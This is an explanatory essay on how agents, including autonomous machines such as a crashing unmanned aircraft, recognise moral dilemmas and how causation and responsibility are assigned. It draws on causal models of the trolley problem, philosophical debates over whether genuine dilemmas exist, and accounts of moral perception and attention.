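# How agents recognise moral dilemmas and how causation and responsibility are assigned to them

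## The basic notions of agency, obligation and responsibility

A moral dilemma is a situation in which an agent has conflicting obligations, none of which overrides the others, so that every option is wrong. People face such situations, and so may machines that select their own actions. This raises the questions of whether the agent can recognise the dilemma and, once it has acted, what it caused and who is responsible for the result.

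Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a framework to deal with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents*, describe a case in which a failure forces an unmanned aircraft to crash. It can reach only two sites, an outpost where the operator's relatives are staying and a small village. The operator can pick the site, leave the choice to the aircraft's software, or wait for the software to choose and then overrule it. If the operator does nothing and the aircraft comes down on the village, investigators will have to ask whether responsibility lies with the operator, the software, the company that wrote it, or perhaps a mechanic who missed the fault.

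Recognising the choice as a dilemma is a separate problem from assigning causation and responsibility for the result. Software that ranked crash sites purely by distance could kill the same villagers without representing the choice as a moral one. Even if the software represented the claims of both groups perfectly, the investigators would still have to work out what it caused and whether it is the kind of thing that can be responsible. If an empty field had also been within reach, there would have been no dilemma, but there would have been serious responsibility to assign for the villagers' deaths.

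The problems are connected, though. In another case from the same paper, an autonomous car on a two-lane road meets a car speeding towards it in its own lane. If it stays in its lane, the other car causes the accident, but if it swerves into the oncoming traffic next to it, it may cause one itself. Belloni and colleagues ask how the software should take that difference into account when deciding what to do, so a judgement about responsibility would be part of the choice.

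### Autonomous agents and moral agents

An autonomous agent is a person or machine that selects its own actions from several available ones, without step-by-step instruction. Engineers distinguish autonomy from automation. An automated washing machine repeats the same actions in the same order with a predictable result, whereas a scouting robot has to adapt to terrain that its makers could not predict. Belloni and colleagues, following earlier work on software agents, define autonomy as a system's capacity to act according to its own goals, perceptions, internal states and knowledge, without outside intervention. They add a qualification that matters for the crashing aircraft. Every autonomous system has a human operator who supervises it at some level, so autonomy is not a property of the machine alone.

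Researchers have not settled on a definition of an AI agent. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of agents as systems that can perform increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed actions across several domains with limited external control. Under that definition, autonomy is only one component of agency, alongside efficacy, generality and goal complexity. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts independently of its user, from capability, which is how well it performs on benchmarks. A system could score very well and still wait for a person's approval before every step. The paper also notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

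*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines moral agency as the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear responsibility for one's conduct. An agent can be autonomous and highly capable without being a moral agent. The standard example of a moral agent is a normal human adult, though philosophers disagree about what qualifies adults. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* describes two main views. Followers of Kant point to the ability to choose based on principles and reasons, while followers of Hume point to feelings such as sympathy, shame and resentment, which make people responsive to one another. On either view, moral agency seems to be a matter of degree, and children, and possibly some animals, may have some of it.

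The word "autonomy" adds to the confusion because it means something more demanding in moral philosophy than in engineering. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012, revised 2023) explains that, in moral philosophy, an autonomous person acts on her own authentic thoughts and motivations and can control her behaviour. In computer science, the term usually means that a system can perform complex tasks in unpredictable environments for long periods without a human in the loop, so an aircraft can be autonomous in this sense without being autonomous in the philosophical one.

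Some systems fall between mere mechanisms and moral agents. The same encyclopedia entry describes three categories proposed by the philosopher James Moor. A cash machine is an "implicit" ethical agent, since its designers built security norms into it and it simply runs. An "explicit" ethical agent uses an ethical model to compute what would be right. A "full" ethical agent can make ethical judgements and justify them, much as people do. Software that weighed the claims of the outpost against those of the village would be an explicit ethical agent, but that alone would not show that it could bear responsibility for the crash. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that current language models cannot bear responsibility. Their outputs may read like moral reasoning, but in Keshet's view a responsible agent must hold commitments and attribute its actions to itself. Other philosophers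 require less, and the disagreement depends largely on which sense of "responsible" they have in mind.

### Senses of responsibility

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made up a story to show how many senses the word "responsible" has. Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* quotes it in full. A ship's captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He was drunk every night of one voyage, and when the ship went down with everyone else aboard, he was responsible for its loss. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors thought him responsible for his actions. He always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The courts found him criminally responsible for his negligence and legally responsible for the loss of life and property.

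A captain is responsible for his passengers' safety in the sense that his position gives him a duty to keep them safe. Hart called this role responsibility, and mothers and doctors have it too. The operator of the unmanned aircraft also has it, before anything goes wrong.

Causal responsibility means only that something brought an outcome about, which is why the captain could ascribe it to the storms. In Johnson's example, a driver runs a stop sign because she is having a heart attack. Her failure to stop is causally responsible for the collision, but she may deserve no blame. The same is true of someone who presses a button without knowing that it detonates a bomb. So the aircraft's software may well be causally responsible for the deaths in the village, whether or not software can be a moral agent.

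Liability responsibility concerns who must pay damages, make compensation or give an explanation. It often accompanies causal responsibility or fault, but the law can separate them. Under strict liability a company may have to pay for the harm done by a defective product although it did everything possible to make the product safe. A court could therefore order the aircraft's manufacturer to compensate the villagers while nobody had shown that the manufacturer did anything wrong. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the label more broadly, for any judgement that singles somebody out as the person to hold responsible among the many causes of an outcome.)

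The doctors in the captain's case attested to his capacity responsibility, the psychological ability to understand and control one's behaviour. It is close to what other writers mean by moral agency.

Blameworthiness builds on these notions. On Johnson's account, a person is typically blameworthy when she had the capacity to understand and control her behaviour, did something she was not supposed to do, and thereby caused a harm. Her example is a night guard at a bank who forgets to check whether a door is locked and so lets a burglar in. The wrongdoing condition makes "blameworthy" stronger than "responsible". A responsible agent is answerable for an outcome because it had control, caused the outcome and could have foreseen it, and a blameworthy agent also deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that some philosophers accept that a person can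 be morally responsible for behaviour that merits neither praise nor blame. This distinction matters in dilemmas because an agent that had only wrong options may have to answer for the one it took, but whether it deserves blame for taking it is a separate question.

Responsibility can also concern the future or the past. A doctor has a responsibility to her patients, meaning an obligation to them. A driver is responsible for failing to stop at a red light, meaning that he can properly be called to account for it. *Healthcare, Responsibility and Golden Opportunities*, which uses both examples, calls these the obligation sense and the accountability sense. Other authors call them "forward-looking" and "backward-looking", or "prospective" and "retrospective". *The Food Warden*, an article on responsibility in synthetic biology, reports a further distinction that the political philosopher Robert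 Goodin drew within forward-looking responsibility. He separated duties, which prescribe a definite action, from responsibilities, which prescribe an outcome to bring about. The aircraft's operator might have a duty to report any failure at once and a responsibility to ensure that nobody on the ground is harmed. Violating either can count as the wrongdoing on which blame depends.

This separates the investigators' question from the software's problem more exactly. A dilemma consists of forward-looking obligations that the agent, here the software, cannot fulfil together. The investigators arrive after the crash and ask about backward-looking responsibility.

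For an agent to be responsible in the backward-looking sense, philosophers usually require three things:

- Control: the agent was able to choose what to do, and outside forces did not completely determine its action.
- Causation: the agent's action caused the outcome.
- Knowledge: the agent knew, or could reasonably have foreseen, that its action might lead to the outcome.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. A man who injures a bystander during a seizure causes the injury without controlling his movements. Someone who flips a switch with no reason to expect that it will set off an explosion acts freely and causes the damage, but lacks the required knowledge. Sources divide the conditions differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing groups control over events with the causal connection and lists freedom to act separately, while *Moral Responsibility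 for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) uses a causal condition and an epistemic one, which concerns knowledge and belief. These differences are partly a matter of classification, but philosophers also disagree about how much each condition requires, especially about whether control requires that the agent could have done otherwise.

### Causal models and the trolley case

Judgements about causation, and about what an agent could have foreseen, rely on claims of the form "if the agent had done something else, this would not have happened". Causal models make such claims precise enough to calculate with. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) introduces these models with the trolley problem, the best-known example in this literature. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get out of its path in time.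 An agent cannot stop the trolley but can pull a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man.

A causal model consists of variables and equations. A variable stands for some feature of the situation that could have had different values. The trolley model has three that matter:

- A is the action: A = 1 if the agent pulls the lever and A = 0 if not.
- O1 is the fate of the five people on the main track: O1 = 1 if they die and O1 = 0 if they live.
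- O2 is the fate of the man on the side track: O2 = 1 if he dies and O2 = 0 if he lives.

These variables are endogenous, which means that the rest of the model ultimately determines their values. The model also has exogenous variables, which stand for factors it does not explain. Only one is needed here, U, which stands for whatever in the agent's background determines whether he pulls the lever.

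An equation gives the value of one endogenous variable as a function of others. With the dependence of the action on U written out, the trolley model has three equations:

A = U

O1 = 1 − A

O2 = A

The equals sign expresses dependence in one direction. O1 depends on A, so changing the agent's action changes what happens to the five, but A does not depend on O1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider only models without loops of dependence, whose variables can be ordered so that none affects an earlier one. In these models, the values of the exogenous variables determine all the others, and solving the equations in order gives their values.

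A context is a choice of values for the exogenous variables. In the context U = 0, the first equation gives A = 0, so the agent leaves the lever alone. The second gives O1 = 1 − 0 = 1 and the third gives O2 = 0, so five people die and the man on the side track lives. The other context, U = 1, gives the opposite result.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever its own equation would have made it, and leaves all the other equations in place. Take the context U = 0, in which the agent did nothing, and ask what would have happened had he pulled the lever. The intervention, written A ← 1, deletes the equation A = U and puts A = 1 in its place. The remaining equations now give

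O1 = 1 − 1 = 0

O2 = 1

so the five would have lived and the one man would have died. U is still 0 throughout. The context has not changed, and the intervention has merely cut the link between the agent's background and his action. In the notation of the paper, the formula [A ← 1](O1 = 0 ∧ O2 = 1) is true in this model and context, where ∧ means "and".

A plain table of actions and results can miss causal differences that the equations capture. In the "loop" version of the case, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, and the agent knows that the trolley will stop only because it hits the man. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in this version, yet the table is identical: if the agent pulls, one dies, and if the agent does nothing, five die. One natural way to write the loop case keeps O2 = A but replaces the equation for the five with O1 =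 1 − O2, since their survival now depends on the man being hit. Only interventions reveal the difference. Suppose we set A ← 1 and O2 ← 0, as if the agent had pulled the lever and the man had jumped clear. The five are then safe in the original model (O1 = 0) but die in the loop model (O1 = 1), because the man's death is a side effect in the original case and the means of rescue in the loop case.

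Neither set of equations represents obligations. O1 = 1 means that five people died, but not that this was wrong or that anybody had a duty to prevent it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner derive judgements of blame from causal models by adding probabilities, which represent the agent's beliefs, and utilities, which represent the agent's preferences. Their "blameworthiness" is narrower than the everyday notion because it applies to single outcomes. An agent who pulls the lever is fully blameworthy for the one death, even though he acted to save five people and most people think pulling the lever is reasonable in the original case.

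Two agents can act in the unmanned aircraft case, so the model needs an action variable for each. Let S be the site that the software selects, and let H be the operator's command, with the value "none" if the operator stays silent. The crash site C equals H if there is a command, and S if there is none. In a context where the operator is silent and the software selects the village, intervening to set S to the outpost moves the crash there, and the villagers live. In a context where the operator has ordered the aircraft onto the village, the same intervention does not move the crash, because C follows the command.

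## What makes a situation a moral dilemma

Whether the unmanned aircraft case is a dilemma depends on the obligations of whoever chooses the crash site. Philosophers disagree about how to define a dilemma in terms of obligations, and about whether any dilemmas exist.

Some definitions of a moral dilemma, such as the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, require a conflict between obligations in which neither overrides the other. Others require that no option be right. The two kinds of definition usually cover the same cases, because an agent who ought to do two incompatible things must leave one undone, and so acts wrongly whichever she chooses.

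An unsolvable conflict between obligations is not necessarily a moral dilemma, because the obligations may be only what the British philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which bind an agent unless something more important outweighs them. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, accepts that such duties can conflict with no solution. He holds that when neither duty overrides the other, the agent's only actual obligation is to satisfy one or the other, so either option is permissible. To exclude this case, philosophers usually specify that the conflicting obligations in a dilemma hold "all things considered".

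A prohibition dilemma is a case in which every feasible action is wrong, and an obligation dilemma is a case in which two incompatible actions are both obligatory. If "obligatory" implies "permissible", a case can be a prohibition dilemma without being an obligation dilemma. *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality* (Vallentyne, 1992) gives the example of a club whose rules absolutely prohibit breaking a promise. A member who has made two conflicting promises has no permissible option. Both promised acts are obligatory in the weak sense that it is wrong to omit either. In a strong sense, an act is obligatory only if it is permissible and no alternative is. Neither promised act is permissible, so the member faces a prohibition dilemma without having conflicting obligations in the strong sense.

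### Conflicts that are not dilemmas

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers someone who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is no longer in his right mind. People ought to return what they borrow, but also to protect others from harm. This moral conflict has a fairly clear answer because protecting people matters more, and the borrower can return the weapon later. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, gives the everyday example of missing a lunch appointment to help the victim of an accident.

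In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, Sayre-McCord (2013) counts a situation as a genuine dilemma only if whatever the agent does is grounds for condemnation, blame or guilt. He points out that people can owe apologies for disappointing legitimate expectations even when they did nothing wrong, so a friend left waiting at a restaurant may deserve an apology without the case being a dilemma.

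A hard choice need not be a dilemma. Sayre-McCord has no doubt that some decisions are so painful that they would damage any sane person who made them, but the pain does not show that every option was wrong. Someone who can help only one of several equally needy people does not necessarily face a dilemma either. If none of them has a particular claim on her help, she does not wrong those she leaves out, even if it would be wrong to help nobody.

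In an epistemic dilemma, a right answer exists but the agent does not know what it is, so whatever she does may turn out to be wrong. Both sides of the debate accept that epistemic dilemmas occur. They disagree about whether there are also genuine dilemmas, which are conflicts that would remain even if the agent knew everything relevant.

### Three test cases

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French forces, but his mother lived with him and he was her one consolation. He believed he ought to fight and also ought to stay. This is an obligation dilemma if neither obligation overrides the other, but that is hard to establish. The student could be almost certain of helping his mother, whereas he might make no difference to the war. Some philosophers think his dilemma was epistemic, meaning that it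 arose only from this uncertainty. On their view, he ought to go if he knew he would help to defeat the Germans, and he ought to stay if he knew he would achieve very little. Others think the obligations would be equally weighty even if he knew the consequences.

In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will die. If she refuses, both will. More information would not obviously help her, since her reasons to save each child seem equally strong. Ranking moral rules would not help either, because her obligations to both children come from the same rule, and a rule cannot override itself. A ranking might settle a conflict between different rules, such as keeping promises and preventing harm, although Ross doubted that either always comes first. Philosophers call cases like Sophie's symmetrical.

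Opponents of dilemmas reply that Sophie has a disjunctive obligation to save one child or the other, which she fulfils whichever she saves. People already reason this way about a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning strangers, and few would say that she does wrong whichever one she saves. The reply may be less convincing for Sophie, who has to condemn one child in order to save the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies her case as a prohibition dilemma, and some philosophers find disjunctive obligations more plausible in obligation dilemmas.

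Suppose a man makes two promises knowing that he cannot keep both. He will break one whatever he does, so if neither promise overrides the other, the case appears to fit both definitions. But McConnell reserves the term "genuine moral dilemma" for conflicts that arise through no fault of the agent. Alan Donagan similarly held that people can get themselves into dilemmas by doing wrong, and that this reveals no deep flaw in moral theory. Thomas Hill thinks that however the man got into trouble, morality must tell him how to act rightly from now on.

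A dilemma does not require several competing values. Sayre-McCord describes a moral theory with a single rule, always to keep one's promises. Even under that theory, an unlucky person whose promises conflict could have no right option.

### Two arguments that dilemmas are impossible

Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would leave no room for genuine dilemmas, and philosophers began to challenge this assumption only in the last sixty years or so. To derive a contradiction from a dilemma, opponents of dilemmas have to add principles about obligation. Sartre's student, for example, apparently ought to join the Free French and also ought not to. These two claims don't contradict each other on their own, because the negation of "he ought to join" is "it is not the case that he ought to join", not "he ought not to join".

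OA means "the agent ought, all things considered, to do A", and CA means "the agent can do A". The symbols ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then". In the student's case, A is joining the Free French and B is staying with his mother. The agglomeration argument combines the principle that "ought" implies "can" with agglomeration, the principle that someone who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both.

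1. OA (he ought to join)
2. OB (he ought to stay)
3. ¬C(A ∧ B) (he cannot do both)
4. O(A ∧ B) → C(A ∧ B) ("ought implies can", applied to doing both)
5. (OA ∧ OB) → O(A ∧ B) (agglomeration)
6. O(A ∧ B) (from 1, 2 and 5)
7. ¬O(A ∧ B) (from 3 and 4)

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. Lines 1 to 3 merely describe the dilemma, so anyone who believes in dilemmas has to give up line 4 or line 5. E. J. Lemmon gave up "ought implies can", treating dilemmas as counterexamples to it. Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen rejected agglomeration, so on their view the student ought to join and ought to stay, but has no obligation to do both. Ruth Barcan Marcus also argued against agglomeration, on different grounds from Williams.

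Fives (2024) explains that Williams regarded agglomeration, the principle that two separate obligations combine into one obligation to do both, as a further requirement that moral philosophers have to introduce before they can reject moral conflicts. In Greek legend, Agamemnon has to decide whether to sacrifice his daughter. If he has an obligation to sacrifice her and another to refuse, he can fulfil either one on its own, but not the combined obligation to do both.

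Agglomeration is still plausible. McConnell observes that if someone ought to do each of several things, it is natural to conclude she ought to do them all. He also notes that logicians model obligation on necessity, and if two things are each necessary, they are necessary together. A defender of dilemmas might answer that obligation could instead resemble ability, since a person may be able to attend either of two meetings but not both.

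However, rejecting the agglomeration principle altogether rules out plausible inferences. If a nurse ought to take a patient's pulse and ought to record it, the nurse surely ought to do both. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, considers Williams's solution too crude because it rejects every application of agglomeration, and proposes to make the principle conditional on "ought implies can". The nurse's obligations would then combine, but the student's would not. This restriction still needs a justification other than the wish to make room for dilemmas.

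The closure argument uses two principles, closure and deontic consistency, and doesn't use "ought implies can" or agglomeration. Closure is the principle that if doing one thing necessarily involves doing another, an agent who ought to do the first also ought to do the second. Deontic consistency is the principle that nobody is ever obliged both to do and not to do the same thing. The symbol □ means "necessarily", given the physical facts.

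1. OA
2. OB
3. ¬C(A ∧ B)
4. □(B → ¬A) (from 3: staying rules out joining)
5. □(B → ¬A) → (OB → O¬A) (closure)
6. O¬A (from 2, 4 and 5)
7. OA → ¬O¬A (deontic consistency)
8. ¬O¬A (from 1 and 7)

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. Philosophers have mostly debated the agglomeration argument, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the argument here is stronger because its principles have a better claim to be conceptual truths. Deontic consistency follows from two ideas that are hard to deny: whatever is obligatory is permissible, and an act is permissible exactly when it is not forbidden.

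Defenders of dilemmas commonly reject closure. Helping a man wounded by robbers requires that a robbery happened, so closure seems to imply that the robbery ought to have happened. But McConnell notes that Lemmon and van Fraassen both accept closure, so they have to give up deontic consistency. Lemmon himself thought that without deontic consistency, the logic of obligation would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

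Sayre-McCord, citing van Fraassen, describes a way to reduce the loss by treating permissibility as relative to a source of obligation. Staying is then permissible relative to the student's duty to his mother and forbidden relative to his duty to fight. Opponents may feel that this avoids the student's question, which is what he ought to do given both duties.

### Whether logic can settle the matter

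Earl Conee, a prominent opponent of dilemmas, finds the principles much more credible than the supposed examples. In 1982 he wrote that a conflict between absolute obligations "is absolutely, unconditionally, and not merely prima facie incredible". In 1989 he further argued that an act is obligatory only if the agent performs it in all of the morally best lives she can then lead. No life can contain two incompatible acts, so on this view they cannot both be obligatory.

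Vallentyne replies that Conee assumes that morality demands the best. Conee could replace "best" with "good enough", but his argument would then work only if the least bad option always counted as good enough. Someone who thinks that breaking a promise is never good enough will say that a person with conflicting promises has no acceptable life open to her.

Donagan accepted that moral rules hold absolutely, but he thought that each contains tacit conditions, which account for its apparent exceptions. A rule about promises, for example, might cover only those that one can keep without doing something wrong. Such conditions could rule out the dilemmas that several absolute rules might seem to make possible. It is difficult to state these conditions without simply declaring that every conflict has a solution.

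Two other papers suggest that the dispute depends on the content of morality and the meaning of "ought" as much as on logic. *The definition of moral dilemmas* (2001) argues that several of the logical arguments look different but rest on the same concept of "ought". *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* says the underlying moral question is whether morality can absolutely prohibit allowing something to happen. If morality absolutely forbids a mother to allow her child's death, then Sophie has no permissible option. This may also explain why Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, found the case against obligation dilemmas much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas. Two acts cannot each be the only permissible one, but the concept of permissibility does not guarantee that any act is permissible.

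Sayre-McCord accepts that the logical arguments are inconclusive and offers a moral one. He thinks that saying Sophie did wrong treats a victim as a wrongdoer because she failed to meet impossible demands. Any moral theory that allows dilemmas and admits that it is unfair to demand the impossible can be given a "fairer counterpart". The two theories are identical except that when the original demands both A and B of someone who cannot do both, the counterpart demands only A or B. The counterpart is better by the original theory's own standards, and Sayre-McCord takes this as grounds for believing that there are no dilemmas.

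An obvious objection is that a set of laws does not become the law of the land just by being fairer. Sayre-McCord replies that morality differs from law because finding some principles morally better gives us a reason to think they are true. Someone who regards the unfairness as a fact of life could reject that step.

### Guilt and regret

The best-known positive argument that moral dilemmas exist starts from how people feel after they choose. If Sartre's student joins the Free French, he will probably feel guilty about abandoning his mother, and if he stays, he will feel guilty about not fighting. Williams and Marcus argued that such feelings can be appropriate as well as predictable. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, and it would be appropriate whatever the student did, then he does wrong whatever he does. Philosophers use the term "moral residue" for this guilt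 and the sense that one owes somebody an apology or compensation.

Opponents agree that some bad feeling is appropriate but deny that it has to be guilt. An army medic who saves a soldier's life by amputating his leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain she causes, but she has no reason to think she did wrong. McConnell holds that regret is appropriate whenever some good is lost or something bad happens, even if it was unavoidable. Guilt and remorse also include the belief that one has acted wrongly. Insisting that the student should feel guilt rather than regret therefore assumes that both his options were wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

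Guilt may not show that someone acted wrongly, even when it is understandable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from a later paper by McConnell, in which a boy on a sled skids under a car and dies. The driver, Bill, did nothing wrong. He was driving safely and could not have seen the boy coming. Yet he feels guilty, and most people would be disturbed if he calmly announced that he had nothing to feel guilty about. Sophie's guilt might likewise reflect the horror of what she had to take part in, without showing whether she acted wrongly.

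### Consistent rules that still conflict

Marcus argued that even if dilemmas exist, the moral code that generates them need not be defective. On her definition, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. One of her cases, which Greenspan (1983) discusses, is a doctor with two patients who need him equally. He ought to save each but cannot save both. The rule that he ought to save his patients is still consistent, because in some possible world no two patients ever need him at once.

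The definition answers the charge of inconsistency but gives the doctor no guidance. A defence attorney has the same problem if she must keep her client's disclosures confidential and must also inform the court when he commits perjury. She could obey both rules if clients never lied under oath, but that doesn't help her decide what to do once her client has lied. Many opponents of dilemmas want a moral theory to identify what an agent may do in her actual situation, and a theory that requires two incompatible actions fails to do this.

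Marcus's definition also means that an agent cannot find every dilemma by searching its rules for contradictions, because consistent rules can conflict in unfavourable circumstances. The agent has to compare its rules with its available options, and machine-checkable definitions are useful for this.

### What an agent would be detecting

A defender of dilemmas would take an agent's report of a dilemma as a description of its situation. The report is true if the obligations conflict and neither overrides the other, and it could remain true even if the agent knew every relevant fact. McConnell would take the report to mean that the agent does not know which obligation prevails. On this view, if the software of the unmanned aircraft could not decide between the outpost and the village, it would have reason to look for missing information, such as the number of people in each place, and to ask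 the operator.

McConnell supports his view by pointing out that people in apparent dilemmas seek advice beforehand and wonder afterwards whether they did the right thing. This makes sense if there is a right answer. If Sartre's student knew that his dilemma was genuine, an adviser could only tell him that he ought to do both things. Defenders of genuine dilemmas can respond that the student does not know whether his is genuine, so he still has a reason to ask. But McConnell argues that they are then admitting they have no criterion for telling genuine dilemmas from apparent ones, and so have no grounds for believing that any particular case is genuine.

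That conclusion seems too strong. Sophie has good grounds for thinking that no missing fact would favour one child over the other. Brink and Sayre-McCord could still say that she has a disjunctive obligation, so this does not prove that both choices are wrong. But opponents of dilemmas need not attribute every apparent dilemma to ignorance. Some could be ties, in which the agent may take either option and further inquiry would not help.

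The same disagreement occurs in research on AI. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, notes that some approaches treat moral disagreement mainly as uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. He holds instead that moral complexity is part of moral reality and that every available action may require a significant moral sacrifice. His practical advice is still close to McConnell's. He recommends that a system keep deliberating when time permits, because it may discover considerations that change its understanding of the situation.

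The views differ more clearly once the aircraft has to come down. If its software faced a genuine dilemma, it did something wrong whichever site it chose. If the sites were tied, its choice was permissible. If one site was better for reasons the software failed to find, it may have made an avoidable mistake.

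## How an agent notices that a situation is morally charged

An agent must notice the facts that create its obligations before it can compare those obligations with its options. Moral sensitivity is the ability to pick out the features of a situation that matter morally. For example, software that ranks crash sites purely by distance lacks this ability.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) includes a case in which an agent could easily miss a morally relevant feature. Ethan volunteers at a cat rescue and inspects homes that might take a cat. On one visit the day is warm, it has recently rained, and he can hear a train and some dogs. The man of the house wears a wrinkled shirt, and boxes and bags cover the floors. The three young children are thin, have holes in their clothes and try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat. He also describes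 what he saw to his boss, who tells him not to tell anyone else. The case ends by asking what else he should do, if anything.

The word "neglect" never appears, but a reader who suspects it will see a conflict between protecting the children and obeying the boss. Suppose Ethan weighs prima facie duties, as Ross recommended, but has noticed only the clutter and the boss's instruction. He could weigh his duties to the cat and to his boss perfectly and still do nothing for the children, because he has not noticed any duty to them. Yaacov similarly points out that an AI system that learns in advance how much weight to give each moral consideration can fail because it misinterprets what it is scoring.

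Philosophers have mostly studied what happens after an agent notices that a situation is morally charged. DesAutels (2012), in *Moral Perception and Responsiveness*, complains that they have said little about how an agent should decide that a situation is an ethical one. Experiments on moral judgement usually hide this problem because participants read an already edited paragraph. Kilov and colleagues call the moral features of such paragraphs "pre-highlighted". The writer leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, uses loaded verbs such as "steal" and "lie", and ends with a forced choice. Readers also expect writers to mention only what matters, so they can assume that the details they read are relevant.

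Philosophers disagree about how people notice that a situation is morally charged. Some think people literally perceive moral properties, some think perception only directs attention to ordinary facts that matter morally, and others think people rely on background rules.

### Perceiving wrongness

Audi (2015) argues in *Moral Perception Defended* that people can perceive that an act is wrong. He distinguishes seeing a wrong deed from seeing its wrongness. A dog can see a stabbing without seeing that it is wrong. Someone who watches a man slash the tyres of another person's car may also see that the act is wrong, but only if she knows whose car it is and understands, at least roughly, why it matters that people don't destroy each other's property.

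Audi explains how people perceive injustice by comparing perception with action. People greet someone by raising a hand, and they see a tree by seeing its colours and shapes. Similarly, he thinks, they perceive an injustice by perceiving the facts that make it unjust. Suppose an aid worker gives the largest box of food to the smallest family in the queue. An observer sees the boxes and the families, and she also has a felt sense that the distribution does not fit the families' needs. In Audi's view, this sense is part of her perception, a direct response to what she sees rather than an inference from a premise.

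The view fits the way people talk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* points out that people often explain how they know an action was wrong by saying that they saw it. Most of them did not reach their moral beliefs by reasoning alone. If perception can justify these beliefs as it justifies the belief that there is a cat in the room, philosophers do not need to posit a special faculty of moral intuition.

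An obvious objection is that the observer sees only the slashing and then judges it wrong. Wrongness has no colour or shape, so it is unclear what seeing it would be like. Audi replies that it is a mistake to expect wrongness to look like anything in that way. Hearing a lie involves no picture either. A related objection is that people can perceive only what affects them, and wrongness does not seem to affect anything. The philosopher Justin McBrayer answers that an act's wrongness depends on natural facts about it, and those facts do affect the observer, so the connection between the wrongness and her perception is not an accident.

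These replies show at most that people could perceive wrongness. Someone who thinks the observer instead makes a very quick judgement can accept everything Audi says about the tyres and the food. It is also hard to see how perception could explain imagined cases, since a reader who suspects neglect in Ethan's case has seen only words on a page. Defenders of moral perception can answer that they claim only that some moral beliefs rest on perception, but they then need another explanation for the rest.

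### Directing attention

In *Attentional Moral Perception*, Vance and Werner (2022) defend a more modest view. They claim that people's attention tends to go to "moral difference-makers", ordinary features that make a moral difference in the situation, such as a wince of pain. They also claim that this attention influences moral judgement, so a change in what someone attends to can change her decision. Both claims could be true even if nobody sees wrongness itself.

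One of Vance and Werner's examples comes from the philosopher Lawrence Blum. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train with no free seats. A woman stands near them with two fairly full shopping bags. John is aware of her but pays her no particular attention, while Joan is distinctly aware that she is uncomfortable. John could accept every moral principle that Joan accepts and still not think of offering his seat. Vance and Werner argue that attention explains why morally skilled people notice what others overlook, and why they recognise a situation as a moral one before applying any theory to it. They think it also explains why such people make fewer mistakes about things like suffering.

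They support the view with a range of experiments. Gantman and Van Bavel flashed words on a screen for 40 to 50 milliseconds, which is close to the limit of what people can consciously see. Participants identified moral words such as "justice" and "victim" faster and more often than other words of similar length and frequency, even after controlling for how positive, extreme or arousing the words were. This is good evidence that moral words attract attention, but weaker evidence that people would notice the children in Ethan's case, which contains almost no such words.

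Garon and colleagues showed participants pictures of everyday dilemmas, such as whether to return a lost wallet, and tracked their eyes. The more often participants looked at the faces, the better they justified their decisions. In another experiment, participants had to say which side of a screen had more dots, but were sometimes paid for choosing a particular side whatever the answer. When they had an incentive to cheat, they attended less to the dots that would have revealed the right answer. People may therefore miss a moral feature partly because noticing it would be against their interests.

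These are correlations, and people who already care about others may look at them more. An experiment by Teoh and colleagues is better evidence that attention affects moral decisions. Participants accepted or rejected ways of dividing money between themselves and an anonymous partner. In some trials, they had to look first at either their own payoff or their partner's, chosen at random. What they looked at first affected how generous they were when they had 1.5 seconds to decide, but not when they had 10. This suggests that attention matters most when an agent has little time.

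Toribio Mateas (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, objects that the evidence is mainly about cognition, not perception. Participants in the money experiment, for instance, were reading numbers and working out what they meant. The objection bears on whether the ability should be called "moral perception", but it matters less to an account of noticing, because attention that depends on thought can still pick out the morally relevant feature.

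Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, accepts that attention explains how people notice morally relevant features but argues that it cannot explain moral knowledge. A listener may hear every word of a racially coded remark and miss its significance because she doesn't know the history behind it. A more fundamental problem is that attention only makes an agent aware of non-moral facts, and it is doubtful that these alone entail a moral conclusion. For example, attention can make Joan aware that a woman is uncomfortable, but it does not by itself lead her to conclude that she should offer the woman her seat.

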